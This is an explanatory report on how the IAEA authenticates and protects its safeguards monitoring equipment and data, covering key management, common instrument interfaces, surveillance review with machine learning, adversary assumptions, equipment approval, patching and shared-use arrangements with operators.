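In 2011 the IAEA put the typical monthly running cost of transmission at about that of a household internet connection. Where no suitable line exists, the agency can use satellites, and three antennas at its headquarters give it global coverage. It still requires a cost–benefit analysis for each new remote system. It found that remote monitoring might not be worthwhile at some light-water reactors in States with an additional protocol.

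The IAEA set up its Remote Monitoring Data Centre in 2007, and by 2010 it was receiving data from 140 surveillance systems and 93 unattended radiation monitors. The centre's software checks signatures, looks for missing and completely black pictures, and compares radiation readings with set thresholds. These checks can show that a record is genuine and complete, but an inspector still has to work out what happened in the hall.

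### Three classes of data

The handbook divides the data into three classes according to who uses them and for what. Inspectors, for example, don't need a camera's temperature, and technicians don't need to know how many casks moved.

| Class | Examples | Who uses it, and when | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification data | Pictures, seal status, radiation readings, operator declarations | Inspectors, typically every few weeks | Always authenticated, and in many cases encrypted |
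| Technical data | Battery charge, temperature, storage space, failures, signs of tampering | Technicians, daily for remote systems | Always authenticated, and encrypted while they reveal a weakness |
| Control data | Commands to set the clock, change the picture interval, run a test or update software | IAEA staff and software, in real time | Always authenticated, sometimes encrypted, with restricted access |

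The IAEA may base conclusions about a facility only on verification data. If a technical record, such as a sign of tampering, matters for a conclusion, the IAEA can include it in the verification data.

Every night, the data centre requests technical data, also called state-of-health data, from the remote systems, and technicians see the results on large screens. Suppose a storage drive fails two days after an inspector's visit and the next visit is three months away. Without remote monitoring, the failure might go unnoticed for 88 days. With nightly collection, a technician can learn of it the next morning and may be able to fix it from Vienna. According to the handbook, remote systems can in principle be much more reliable than equipment that technicians service at fixed intervals.

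These data need authentication because an intruder could otherwise disable a camera and forge an "all well" message to conceal the tampering. Some of the data also need encryption, and the handbook gives a report of a weak battery as an example.

Suppose a camera reports that its backup battery has failed. It still runs on mains power, and its pictures are as trustworthy as before. But anyone who read the report would know that a power cut would stop the camera immediately, whereas a DCM-14 with a working battery could keep running for up to ten days. A power cut is also easy to pass off as an accident. The report is harmless once the battery has been replaced.

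The technicians' daily review may be delayed by up to three working days, so they might not look at a Friday-night failure until the following Wednesday. The repair takes longer still, and the report has to stay confidential throughout.

Control data can do the most damage, because they change what an instrument records. Suppose somebody sends a camera a forged command to take a picture every hour instead of every ten minutes. The camera will keep producing genuine pictures with valid signatures, but it may miss a removal that takes 20 minutes. An intruder who only reads the commands may still learn how much movement triggers a recording. Users of many devices must therefore log in with both a password and a physical token.

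### Managing the keys

All these checks depend on the IAEA having the right key for each device. In *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, Coram, Hymel and colleagues explain how Sandia made this easier over four generations of a battery-powered electronic seal.

In the first generation, each seal shared two secret keys with the inspectorate, one for authentication and one for encryption. Somebody had to load both keys by hand into the seal and the inspectorate's computer. A thousand seals would need 2,000 secret keys, and anyone who stole a seal's two keys could forge its messages.

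But shared keys require much less computation, which matters for a seal whose battery has to last for years. They also allow simpler electronics, which makes it easier for an inspectorate that distrusts the manufacturer to take a few seals apart and check them for hidden features.

In the second generation, each seal generates its own key pair and signs its messages with the private key, which never leaves the seal. The seal sends the public key to the inspectorate when it first connects, but it does so over a network that the operator controls.

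In a man-in-the-middle attack, the operator could intercept the public key and send his own in its place. He could then intercept each message, change it and sign it with his own private key. The signature would match the key the inspectorate had received. Encrypting the connection makes this attack much harder, but in this generation somebody still had to load the encryption key by hand, and an intruder might steal it.

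The third generation prevents the attack with a signing authority, a device the inspectorate controls. Before a seal leaves a secure location, such as headquarters, the signing authority signs the seal's public key. The inspectorate's computer already has the authority's public key, so it can check the signature. An operator who substitutes his own key can't produce the authority's signature on it.

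The seal can use the same method to check that commands really come from the inspectorate.

The fourth generation no longer requires anyone to load encryption keys. The seal and the inspectorate's computer can create a new shared key over the network at any time, using temporary key pairs that they then discard. An adversary who recorded years of encrypted messages and later extracted the seal's permanent key still could not read them. Sandia aimed to have all its monitoring devices working this way by the end of 2016.

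Under this arrangement, the inspectorate has to guard only the signing authority's key pair very closely, instead of thousands of pairs. This is far more practical, but anyone who stole the authority's private key could make a false seal that the inspectorate's computers would accept as genuine.

The IAEA has its own version of this arrangement, a public key infrastructure that issues keys and certifies who owns them. *The IAEA's Universal Instrument Token* (Naumann and Schwier, 2014) describes a small security device, usually plugged into an instrument's USB port, that stores the instrument's private key in tamper-protected hardware. The IAEA's internal certification authority certifies the matching public key, as Sandia's signing authority does for the seals.

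Naumann and Schwier considered the signing of instrument data impractical to defeat after the token's introduction in 2014, provided that people followed the correct procedures. That condition covers a lot, including how staff enrol each token and who has access to the certification authority. The token protects only the key. If somebody altered the instrument's software, the token would presumably sign the false readings, so the instrument still needs a tamper-indicating enclosure.

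The IAEA chooses key lengths mainly by how long the data need protection. A battery warning may be sensitive for a week, but a picture of a sealed cask could be sensitive for decades, by which time a key that is long enough today may be too short.

### Common interfaces

By 2012 the IAEA had a large network of many kinds of instruments, and it began to write common requirements for them. The result was RAINSTORM (Real-time And Integrated Stream-Oriented Remote Monitoring). Brunhuber and Morgan explain that the requirements, published in 2013, apply to all new safeguards instruments capable of remote monitoring.

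RAINSTORM instruments deliver their data over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use to fetch pages. A collection computer can therefore request data from a seal the same way it does from a radiation monitor. If the connection breaks during a large download, HTTP also lets the computer fetch only the missing part of the file. RAINSTORM requires public-key cryptography instead of secret keys shared in advance.

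The requirements cover Sandia's seals, a monitor that measures uranium enrichment as gas flows through a pipe, and the laser scanner that checks welds. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) also lists the NGSS as compliant.

Brunhuber and Morgan report that sample software is available under an open-source licence, so manufacturers don't have to write everything themselves and outsiders can look for mistakes. But one undetected mistake in shared software could affect many instruments at once.

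RAINSTORM is for safeguards instruments, but operators also have many sensors that would be useful to an inspectorate. Sandia and the European Commission developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) for these. It sits on the cable between an operator's sensor and the control computer, copies the data as they pass, then signs and encrypts the copy. The operator's computer still receives its data. Finch and colleagues describe the copy as byte-by-byte, so the inspectorate receives what the sensor sent, not the operator's summary.

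*Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (2012) reports a demonstration of an EDAS prototype for Euratom and the IAEA at Ispra, Italy, in April 2010. The prototype signed data from a laser scanner and two models of pressure sensor in real time. It worked only with sensors that used one of two common types of serial port. Sandia later field-tested EDAS at Springfields, a nuclear fuel site in England.

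EDAS protects the data only once it has copied them. The operator still owns the sensor and could recalibrate it or feed a false signal into the cable between the sensor and EDAS. The developers therefore want to install EDAS as close to the sensor as possible, for the same reason that Tolk and colleagues want early signing. EDAS also raises the question of who may use and repair shared equipment, which a later section covers.

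### Reviewing the pictures

If 1,400 cameras each took a picture every ten minutes, they would produce about 200,000 pictures a day and more than 70 million a year. Most would show a hall where nothing was happening. For more than two decades, inspectors reviewed surveillance pictures with a program called GARS (General Advanced Review Station), which the IAEA originally designed for the DCM-14.

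GARS decrypts the pictures, checks their signatures and can display several cameras side by side. It also has scene-change detection to reduce the number of pictures an inspector must examine. In its simplest form, this compares each picture with the one before and counts the pixels that have changed noticeably. If the count in a chosen part of the picture, such as the store's gate, exceeds a threshold, the program flags the picture for the inspector.

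This method can't distinguish a spent-fuel cask from a forklift, and a flickering lamp may also trigger it. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but makes the program more likely to miss a small or distant object. An operator who knew the threshold could try to stay below it, which is another reason to keep such settings confidential.

The inspector then compares the flagged pictures with the operator's declaration. Suppose the pictures from Tuesday afternoon show a cask leaving through the gate. If the operator declared that transfer, and the seal log and radiation readings match it, the inspector can accept it. If the operator did not declare it, or if several pictures are missing from that afternoon, the IAEA has to ask for an explanation and may have to measure the material again.

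For this comparison, the IAEA must also be able to trust that the declaration hasn't changed. Operators and State authorities can send declarations to a "safeguards mailbox" as signed and encrypted email attachments, and the State quickly receives confirmation that they have arrived. The signature prevents senders from later denying that they sent the declaration. The handbook also requires a time of declaration, so an auditor can see whether the operator declared the transfer before or after it happened.

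The IAEA and Euratom developed a replacement for GARS, which had become increasingly difficult to maintain. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* describes the new program, which plays synchronised pictures from several cameras so an inspector can follow a cask from one camera's view to the next. It detects motion better than GARS and lets an inspector save a half-finished review and return to it later. The developers took feedback from inspectors who tested the program as confirmation that it would significantly reduce review time. The feedback is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much time inspectors would save or how many events they would miss.

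### Machine learning

The developers also designed NGSR so that they could add machine learning later. Software trained on examples could recognise a cask and ignore the forklift, whereas ordinary scene-change detection would flag both.

In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss artificial intelligence. The workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), states that AI already makes reviewing surveillance footage more efficient. It suggests exploring models trained on both images and text to identify unexpected movements, and using AI to detect early signs of malfunction in surveillance equipment. But it rules out letting AI replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions, and calls for people to validate the software's output.

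The workshop report gives no error rates. In one earlier experiment, a neural network achieved a mean average precision of 92.9% at finding spent-fuel casks in 475 surveillance images. This score reflects both how many of the casks the software found and how many of its detections were correct, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share of casks the software would miss, much less the share of diversions.

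How much errors matter depends on their type. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes takes 12,960 in 90 days. If software wrongly flagged 1% of them, the inspector would have about 130 unnecessary pictures to look at, which is far better than looking at all of them.

Missed casks are more serious. Suppose the software has a 5% chance of missing a cask in any one picture, and a removal appears in two pictures. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing it in both would be 1 in 400. But if the software misses the cask in one picture because the hall is dark, it will probably miss it in the next for the same reason, so the true chance could be close to 1 in 20.

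A shortage of pictures also makes the software difficult to train and test. In 2023 Sandia introduced Limbo, a dataset of real and synthetic images of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment. Open Nuclear Network's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards* explains that Sandia made synthetic images because so few real ones were public. The IAEA has many more pictures, but presumably almost all of them show routine operations. Developers can use such pictures to measure how well software recognises a cask, but measuring how well it would recognise a diversion disguised as routine work is much harder.

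## Who is assumed to be the adversary, and how is equipment approved?

The IAEA assumes that its adversary is the plant's operator, backed by the host State. This design assumption doesn't mean that the IAEA suspects a particular State. Such an adversary is much stronger than a burglar or an outside hacker, because the operator already controls the building and the power supply, and the State could provide laboratories and codebreakers.

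Haddal, DeLand and colleagues point out in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* that owners of computer equipment usually see installation and use as a fairly low-risk period, because they control who gets near the machine. Safeguards equipment is installed and used in somebody else's building, so for the IAEA that period is potentially high-risk.

### The national-level threat

Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, call this adversary the "National Level Threat". They assume that he:

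- knows everything about the system except the passwords and the secret or private keys
- can probably get a copy of the device and practise on it
- has a State's computing power, and experts who may know of software flaws that nobody has made public
- can make exact counterfeits of housings and other parts
- has complete access to everything outside the sealed enclosures, including the cables
- can measure the device's electromagnetic emissions, and change its surroundings with shielding or radiation sources
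- has plenty of time

Many of the design choices in the previous sections follow from this list. If the adversary can counterfeit a housing, the box or its seal needs features he can't reproduce, such as the random scratches inside a cap seal. If he can take apart a copy of the device, sharing one key across all devices would be dangerous, because he could extract it from a single stolen camera. Because he can reach the cables, instruments have to sign their data before it leaves the enclosure.

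The adversary is assumed not to have the keys and not to be able to open a sealed enclosure without leaving evidence. If either assumption is false for a device, the IAEA can no longer rely on that device's records.

Tolk and Zendel report that the IAEA's partners, frustrated by the restrictions, often ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that in many cases such trust would let a partner alter the equipment or the data, so the IAEA's conclusion would no longer be independent. Unless the IAEA's Director General issues a directive granting that trust, the IAEA has to treat every partner as a potential adversary.

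### Why the answer may be "I don't know"

People often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with IAEA equipment or data. According to Tolk and Zendel, if the equipment lacked adequate protection, the only valid answer is "I don't know".

Suppose that before looking at a device, an inspector thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody has tampered with it. If the device has no tamper protection, it will look the same whether or not anyone has tampered with it, so if she finds nothing wrong, the chance is still 1 in 100.

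Now suppose the device has protection that would reveal 95% of tampering attempts and never gives a false alarm. The chance that somebody tampered and left no trace is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. The chance that nobody tampered is 0.99. After a clean inspection, the probability of tampering is therefore

0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. The inspector still can't say that nobody tampered with the device, but she has a reason to think it unlikely.

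The 95% figure is invented, and the IAEA doesn't appear to publish real figures for its devices. Adding protection later can't make old records trustworthy, because a proper enclosure fitted in June provides no evidence about what happened to the camera in May.

Authentication also protects an honest operator. Tolk and colleagues warn that without it, a data error or a third party's interference could put the operator under needless suspicion of diverting material.

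### Designers, suppliers and assessors

Approval starts with the requirements, before anyone has built a prototype. Tolk and Zendel say that adding authentication to a finished design has proved expensive and may be impossible. For example, if the electronics that digitise a signal are in an ordinary cabinet across the room, a software update can't fix the problem because the electronics need to be inside a sealed enclosure.

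The requirements also have to cover what the device should not contain. Haddal and colleagues recommend removing any feature without a current need, such as a Bluetooth radio. Leaving out the hardware is safer than switching it off in software, because somebody could switch it on again without the owner noticing. *Cybersecurity Assessment Methodology for International Safeguards* (2016), from a one-year study by Sandia and the Idaho National Laboratory, similarly notes that Bluetooth and GPS, which earlier safeguards equipment lacked, each give an attacker a new way in.

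Hadfi reports that the IAEA used independent third-party assessments to check how reliable the suppliers for the NGSS cameras were. Few customers buy safeguards equipment, so anyone in the supply chain can easily guess who will use it. A reliable supplier could still employ somebody who secretly changes the code, so Haddal and colleagues also recommend auditing design and manufacturing sites, vetting subcontractors and keeping development networks off the internet. They admit that they knew little about how manufacturers make the equipment, so their list is better read as advice than as a description of IAEA practice.

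Before the IAEA authorises a device, somebody also has to try to defeat it. Tolk and colleagues describe two forms of this test, a vulnerability review by IAEA experts and a vulnerability assessment by an outside party. Haddal and colleagues say the reviewers are independent and come from a different Member State support programme than the developers. States use these programmes to give the IAEA money, staff and laboratory time. If an American programme developed a seal, for instance, a German one might try to defeat it.

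According to *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), a negative result at this stage can delay the IAEA and cost it considerable money, or stop it from using the device at all. In 1998, the General Physics Institute in Moscow suggested that assessors instead work with the designers from the earliest possible stage. An American-sponsored project used this method to develop the VOID-3, an adhesive label seal for the IAEA.

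The method costs more at the start and delays deployment. Assessors who helped shape a design may also find it harder to question its basic assumptions, so it would probably be wise to have someone else do the final review.

Even in a good assessment, a positive result means only that the designers fixed every weakness a particular team found in the time it had. The assumed adversary has more time and can wait for new tools. The IAEA keeps the detailed findings confidential, with good reason, so outsiders can judge the assessment process but not how often devices fail it.

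### The cameras that failed near neutrons

Equipment must also withstand conditions in the plant. The qualification criteria that the IAEA shares with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, include four series of tests, covering normal operation, heat and humidity, mechanical stress and electromagnetic interference. In the late 1990s the criteria did not cover radiation, even though the equipment would be used in nuclear plants.

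*Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, reports that the new digital cameras based on the DCM-14 had only one failure in 170 unit-months of field tests (equivalent to ten cameras running for 17 months). The IAEA approved digital surveillance in July 1998 and began installing it soon afterwards. Over the next year, some cameras failed, changing the dates and times on their images and losing their internal settings.

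The designer suspected an oscillator circuit and issued new firmware in December 1999. But between March and June 2000, upgraded cameras failed in the same way. The IAEA could not reproduce the fault with magnetic pulses, electrical tests or communication tests. In August 2000 the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany bombarded a DCM-14 camera with neutrons, and all the symptoms appeared.

The cause was single-event upsets. A neutron has no electric charge, but when it hits an atom in a chip, it can release charged particles. These leave a trail of loose charge that can flip a stored bit. If that bit belongs to the clock, the date will be wrong even if the chip is undamaged.

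Someone hiding the removal of a cask would also want a false date. If an upset changed the clock before the module signed a picture, the wrong date would still have a valid signature. An inspector who didn't know about the neutrons could easily have mistaken the fault for tampering, or tampering for the fault.

Pepper and colleagues identify three weaknesses in how the IAEA developed equipment:

1. The requirements were incomplete. They didn't mention radiation, so the developer didn't design the camera to withstand it.
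2. The IAEA didn't test the equipment adequately before it reached the field.
3. Nobody checked the specifications when the cameras went into new environments. During 2000 the IAEA installed some of them where neutron dose rates were high.

The third weakness is the hardest to fix with laboratory tests, because a device can pass every test for one room and then be installed in another. Records were also poor. When the American company Wyle Laboratories tested eight camera systems to find their limits, it had no written document describing the expected conditions and had to get them by telephone.

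Wyle found that the equipment withstood humidity, extreme temperatures and vibration well, but radiation remained a problem. At one neutron level the camera suffered upsets but kept working, and at ten times that level it stopped. The possible remedies were to move the electronics out of the reactor containment, harden the circuits, add shielding, or redesign the system to tolerate upsets. Pepper and colleagues considered none of these ideal. Moving the electronics, for example, would presumably require protecting a longer cable.

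The United States support programme spent more than $500,000 finding and correcting the problems, not counting the independent tests. For comparison, the IAEA was spending about $2.5 million a year on new digital surveillance equipment.

### From a 90-day test to disposal

According to Haddal and colleagues, the IAEA tests all systems at its headquarters before installing them. The test for an unattended system typically lasts 90 days, which represents the interval between inspectors' visits. Technicians can find manufacturing defects, configuration errors and parts that fail early while the equipment is still easy to reach.

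The test is much less useful for finding rare faults. Suppose a system breaks down at random, once a year on average. Its chance of getting through 90 days without a failure is

*e*^(−90/365) ≈ 0.78,

so it would pass nearly four times out of five. The IAEA needs experience with many units to learn how reliable a design is, and must still plan for failures. Nor does the test show whether a device contains a hidden function, since somebody who added one would want the device to behave normally while the IAEA was watching. Haddal and colleagues therefore recommend that testers also look for counterfeit components and for parts that weren't in the design.

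Authorisation is the IAEA's decision that a type of equipment is acceptable for safeguards use. Before making that decision, the IAEA should verify that the equipment meets the users' requirements, assess its security and expected reliability, and prepare instructions and training. The process can take several years.

An approved device still has to reach the plant without interference. Tolk and colleagues require a sealed tamper-indicating enclosure during shipment and installation, and in any storage that the IAEA hasn't approved. They don't consider a locked cabinet sufficient, because a lock can be picked without leaving a trace. Haddal and colleagues suggest collecting equipment directly from the manufacturer or using a trusted carrier.

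Haddal and colleagues advise checking the hash of software when it arrives from the supplier and again after installation. They also advise getting the correct hash through a separate channel, such as the telephone, so that an intruder can't easily replace both the software and the hash.

Once the equipment is in use, inspectors check its tamper-indicating surfaces under a plan that combines systematic and random inspections. Tolk and colleagues think that if the device also monitors itself well enough, inspectors may need to examine the surfaces only after something unusual has happened. This would reduce visits but make the IAEA more dependent on the electronics.

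Every system also needs a recovery plan for making it trustworthy again after a possible compromise. If a seal has erased its keys, for example, staff could examine or replace it and issue new keys. Future messages would then be as trustworthy as before, but the gap in continuity of knowledge would remain.

A retired device may still contain data, and an adversary who obtains it can study its tamper protection at leisure. Haddal and colleagues recommend erasing the device's data and software and keeping it in custody until it is destroyed. They also advise against returning equipment to the manufacturer for repair when avoidable, because each trip gives someone another chance to alter it.

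### Why patches are slow

Installing security patches promptly is usually good practice on an office computer, but a patch to a safeguards instrument changes the software that the assessors examined, so their conclusion may no longer apply. A malicious patch could also do more harm than most outside attacks, because the device would accept it as legitimate.

Tolk and Zendel want the IAEA to approve and install all upgrades and patches on instruments it shares with a partner. Tolk and colleagues say that a change may require a new vulnerability review or assessment, depending on its scope and complexity. Haddal and colleagues recommend another review after any modification, before the equipment goes into use. Applied strictly, this would make even a one-line correction slow and costly, but exempting small changes would require someone to decide reliably which changes are small.

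The cameras' neutron problem is a reason to be cautious about fixes. The December 1999 firmware was meant to stop the failures but didn't, because the designer had misidentified the cause. Pepper and colleagues warn that a correction can also introduce a new fault, and they want a new design review after every modification.

But waiting to install a patch is also risky, because once it is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. If a software company issues a patch every month and the IAEA takes three months to review each one, the agency's instruments will always be about three months behind, with flaws that a well-equipped adversary may already understand.

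The IAEA can reduce this problem by having less to patch. An instrument with few features and no direct internet connection has fewer flaws that an outsider can reach.

Slow approval also delays the replacement of whole generations of equipment. According to Hadfi, the NGSS took more than five years to develop, and a long rollout followed. Haddal and colleagues worry that a device designed for today's threats may be inadequate five to ten years later. Because the IAEA can't upgrade every unit at once, it has several versions in the field. Pepper and colleagues therefore want it to keep an exact record of each unit's configuration. Without one, it couldn't tell which cameras still had a known flaw.

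### Cyber security and newer cryptography

The 2016 study by Sandia and Idaho responded to a gap in the IAEA's published guidance, which covered protecting nuclear facilities from cyber attack but didn't specifically address safeguards equipment. IAEA specialists were already working on the problem. The programme for the IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards* (2014) lists a talk by Naumann on analysing safeguards instruments with attack trees, diagrams that start from an attacker's goal and branch into the possible ways to reach it.

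In the newest official list of needs, *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026), the IAEA asks for outside help to detect and deal with breaches of unattended systems quickly, and to evaluate those systems' vulnerabilities, particularly to new technology. Its example is checking the integrity of conduit. This need is not among the 17 it ranks highest, although next-generation surveillance cameras are. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026) also lists information security as a topic.

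Neither document mentions new cryptographic algorithms, which the IAEA will eventually need if large quantum computers become practical. Anyone with such a computer could work out a private key from the matching public key, at least for the public-key methods in common use, and then forge signatures. Preneel (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, cites a 2025 estimate by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that, at the conservative end, such a computer would take 15 years to build.

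By Richter's estimates of development time and service life, a safeguards camera whose design began in 2026 could still be signing pictures fifteen years later, in 2041.

Encrypted pictures could be at risk sooner, because an adversary can record them today and keep them until he can decrypt them. The risk depends on how long their contents stay sensitive. The temporary keys in Sandia's fourth-generation seals wouldn't prevent later decryption if the devices agree on those keys using the same vulnerable mathematics.

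The nuclear field has begun to discuss quantum technology. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) held a panel on it in April 2026, but the panel covered the security of nuclear materials and facilities rather than safeguards instruments (VCDNP, *Preparing for the Future*, 2026). The IAEA doesn't seem to have published a plan for moving its cameras and seals to quantum-resistant algorithms, or any recent vulnerability assessment of a particular device. It may well have both and keep them confidential.

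### How much can the IAEA reveal about a device?

The assumption that the adversary knows everything except the keys is similar to Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Naumann and Schwier describe IAEA practice in these terms, saying that it uses well-established algorithms based on global standards and keeps secret keys in certified, tamper-protected devices. Outside experts can look for flaws in a public algorithm, and a host State can check that the equipment does what the IAEA claims.

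Yet Tolk and Zendel also warn that safeguards may be easier to defeat if operators know exactly how the equipment performs. Their two statements are compatible because a key protects the record but doesn't improve the measurement. An operator who knows which algorithm a camera uses still can't forge its signature. But if he knows how large a change a detector can miss, he may be able to stay below that limit while every record remains genuine.

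In the earlier example, removing a cask takes 20 minutes. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes will catch the removal even if the operator knows the exact schedule. A camera that takes one every 30 minutes would catch two removals in three if their timing were random, but none if the operator knew the schedule, so it is useful only while the schedule stays secret.

It is therefore safer to assess equipment as if the operator knew its detection limits, and to treat any secrecy about them as extra protection. The IAEA can replace a stolen key fairly quickly, but it may have to change an instrument if its detection limit leaks. Some facts, such as a current calibration error or a failed battery, need to stay secret for a time because no design can keep every instrument working perfectly every day.

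Haddal and colleagues recommend limiting what outsiders can learn about delivery schedules and about why a device has a particular requirement. These limits are harder to keep when the operator owns the instrument or receives its data.

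## What happens when the operator or the State shares the equipment?

Joint-use equipment is hardware that the inspectorate shares, or whose data it shares, with an operator, a State or a regional inspectorate. The IAEA may own a camera and pass some of its pictures to the State authority, or a plant may own a neutron detector and give the IAEA a copy of the signal. Either side can propose such an arrangement (IAEA, 2014). Portable devices also count. For example, a State authority might lend IAEA inspectors its viewer for seeing the faint blue glow of spent fuel under water.

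IAEA inspectors relied on an operator's instruments as early as 1969, when the agency first inspected a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates plutonium from spent fuel. According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), the inspectors at the plant, in West Valley, New York, mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down what the instruments showed. An important lesson was that the IAEA needed more measurements of its own. Joint use brings the operator's instruments back into the inspection, with protections that the inspectors at West Valley didn't have.

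### The case for sharing

The standard safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to make full use of the State's own system of accounting and control and to avoid unnecessary duplication. If a plant already has a good neutron detector at the right spot, a second one beside it is hard to justify under that rule.

Sharing can also be a practical necessity in modern plants, where machines move the material through closed process lines and sometimes only the operator can put an instrument where the IAEA needs one. Tolk and Zendel call sharing "the only viable solution" for safeguarding increasingly automated plants both efficiently and effectively.

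Sharing can also reduce cost and radiation dose. Suppose the IAEA and the State authority each have a detector in a radioactive area, and each detector needs four service visits a year. With one shared detector, technicians make four visits instead of eight, and their total dose falls by about half. The operator has less equipment to accommodate and fewer people to escort.

### The case against it

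The most basic objection to sharing equipment is that two parties who read the same instrument have only one measurement between them. If the detector reads 2% too low, the operator's and the IAEA's figures will both be 2% too low, and they will still agree. One way the IAEA checks shared equipment for such errors is by measuring a reference item whose contents it already knows.

A procedure can have a blind spot too. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, the IAEA learned that the operator filtered samples before analysing them, so the analysis missed any plutonium in undissolved fuel particles. Ehinger and Johnson don't suggest that the operator meant to deceive anyone, and the quantities were very small. But an inspectorate that accepted the operator's results unchecked would have missed the same plutonium.

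Authenticity is also harder to establish, because the partner may have chosen, installed or repaired the device. A partner who knows exactly how well the device performs, or who can watch its readings, may find it easier to evade. Tolk and Zendel point out that a potential adversary can learn from shared data when equipment has failed, which they consider especially troublesome with seals. Someone who learns that a seal has stopped working may have time to open the container before the IAEA replaces the seal.

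Authenticating shared equipment can also cost more than sharing saves, so the IAEA requires that the cost not exceed the saving. For example, if sharing an operator's detector saves the IAEA $200,000 on equipment, but the tamper-indicating conduit and its inspection cost $30,000 a year, the IAEA would spend $300,000 on authentication over ten years, $100,000 more than it saved.

### The IAEA's conditions

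The IAEA's policy on joint use, known internally as Policy Paper 20, took effect on 26 April 2006. The policy itself doesn't seem to be public, but Tolk and his co-authors describe its main consequences:

- The Deputy Director General who heads the safeguards department approves each arrangement.
- Assessors carry out a vulnerability analysis of the equipment as the partners will use it, in addition to the one that precedes its authorisation.
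- The equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals, which the IAEA and its partner use together.
- The partner can't open the equipment unless the IAEA is present, and IAEA staff maintain the parts that matter for security.
- The IAEA approves all upgrades and software patches, and usually installs them itself.
- The written arrangement settles who will calibrate the equipment and carry out other routine maintenance.

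The second analysis is necessary because sharing changes what an adversary can learn. A camera might be adequate when only the IAEA receives its pictures. If the State also receives them, it can see which parts of the hall the camera covers badly and notice immediately when the pictures stop. The earlier analysis didn't include an adversary with that information.

For the operator, the restrictions matter most when something breaks. The operator's technicians can open an ordinary plant instrument and replace a failed part at any time, but they have to wait for an inspector if the instrument is under an IAEA seal. In return, as Tolk and colleagues note, the operator doesn't pay to maintain the sealed parts.

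The operator may also have to wait for the data. Tolk and colleagues conclude that joint use may not be appropriate if the delay would cause significant problems. Sharing is therefore a poor fit for an instrument that the operator needs for minute-to-minute process control, unless the IAEA accepts that the operator will see the readings first.

When equipment can't meet all the requirements, the IAEA and its partner have to agree on extra measures to make up for the weakness. The IAEA can also use data from an operator's untrusted instrument as a consistency check on other evidence, without treating the instrument as joint-use equipment.

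In an early example at the Karlsruhe plant, inspectors copied events by hand from the strip-chart recorders of 25 selected tanks, where pens traced the operator's readings on moving paper. They used the accumulated records several times to resolve discrepancies or confirm the operator's declarations. Nobody had authenticated the data, but Ehinger and Johnson argue that to falsify it, the operator would have had to coordinate false traces on many recorders by hand. When liquid moves between tanks, the level in the first has to fall and the level in the second has to rise at the right time and by the right amount.

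That argument would be weaker for a modern plant than it was for paper records, because a computer that collects the readings from all 25 tanks could calculate a consistent set of false ones in a moment.

### Declaring before seeing the data

The IAEA generally avoids sharing measurement data, although almost every joint-use arrangement involves some sharing. When the IAEA does share data, the operator must submit its declaration before seeing the readings. Tolk and Zendel's reason is that an operator who knew the readings could adjust its declaration to exploit measurement errors. The handbook gives the same reason for keeping some readings confidential.

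Suppose a plant has 400 items that should each contain 10 kg of nuclear material. The IAEA measures each item, and the measurement errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05 kg. The operator removes 0.05 kg from every item but still declares 10 kg for each.

No single item looks suspicious. It contains 9.95 kg, and the shortfall is no bigger than an ordinary measurement error. But the shortfalls add up to

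400 × 0.05 = 20 kg,

while the random errors partly cancel. The standard error of the total is

√400 × 0.05 = 1 kg.

The IAEA's measured total will therefore be about 20 kg below the declared total, a difference of 20 standard errors, which chance alone would practically never produce. If the material were plutonium, the missing 20 kg would be two and a half significant quantities.

If the operator sees the IAEA's readings before he writes his declaration, he can declare roughly what the instrument found for each item. He can add a little random variation so that his figures don't match the readings suspiciously well.

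| Case | Declared total | Expected IAEA total | Expected difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 4,000 kg | 4,000 kg | 0 kg |
| 0.05 kg removed from each item, declaration written first | 4,000 kg | 3,980 kg | 20 kg, or 20 standard errors |
| 0.05 kg removed from each item, declaration written after seeing the readings | about 3,980 kg | 3,980 kg | about 0 kg |

In the last case the declaration is almost true, but the comparison no longer tests anything, because the operator took his figures from the IAEA's. The 20 kg still has to be accounted for. If 4,000 kg went into the process and the operator declares only 3,980 kg at the end, he might say that the rest is stuck in pipes, or that somebody mismeasured the liquid at the start. The IAEA could still discover the loss from the plant's overall balance, but measurements of liquids and residues are often less precise, and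 20 kg could be much harder to distinguish from ordinary error.

The figure of 20 standard errors also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the instrument's calibration is uncertain by 0.02 kg in a way that affects every reading equally. This error doesn't cancel over 400 items but grows to 8 kg. The total uncertainty is then

√(1² + 8²) ≈ 8.1 kg,

and a loss of 20 kg is only about 2.5 standard errors. The IAEA would still have reason to investigate, but it could no longer dismiss chance. Good calibration is therefore as important as withholding the readings.

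An operator-owned instrument creates a more awkward problem because the operator may see the readings before he declares anything. If his computer displays them as they arrive, no rule about releasing the IAEA's copy can prevent this. The IAEA then needs another measurement that he can't see in advance, such as a laboratory analysis of randomly chosen samples. Authenticating the copied signal shows that he didn't alter it on the way to the IAEA, but it doesn't stop him from using the readings to prepare his declaration.

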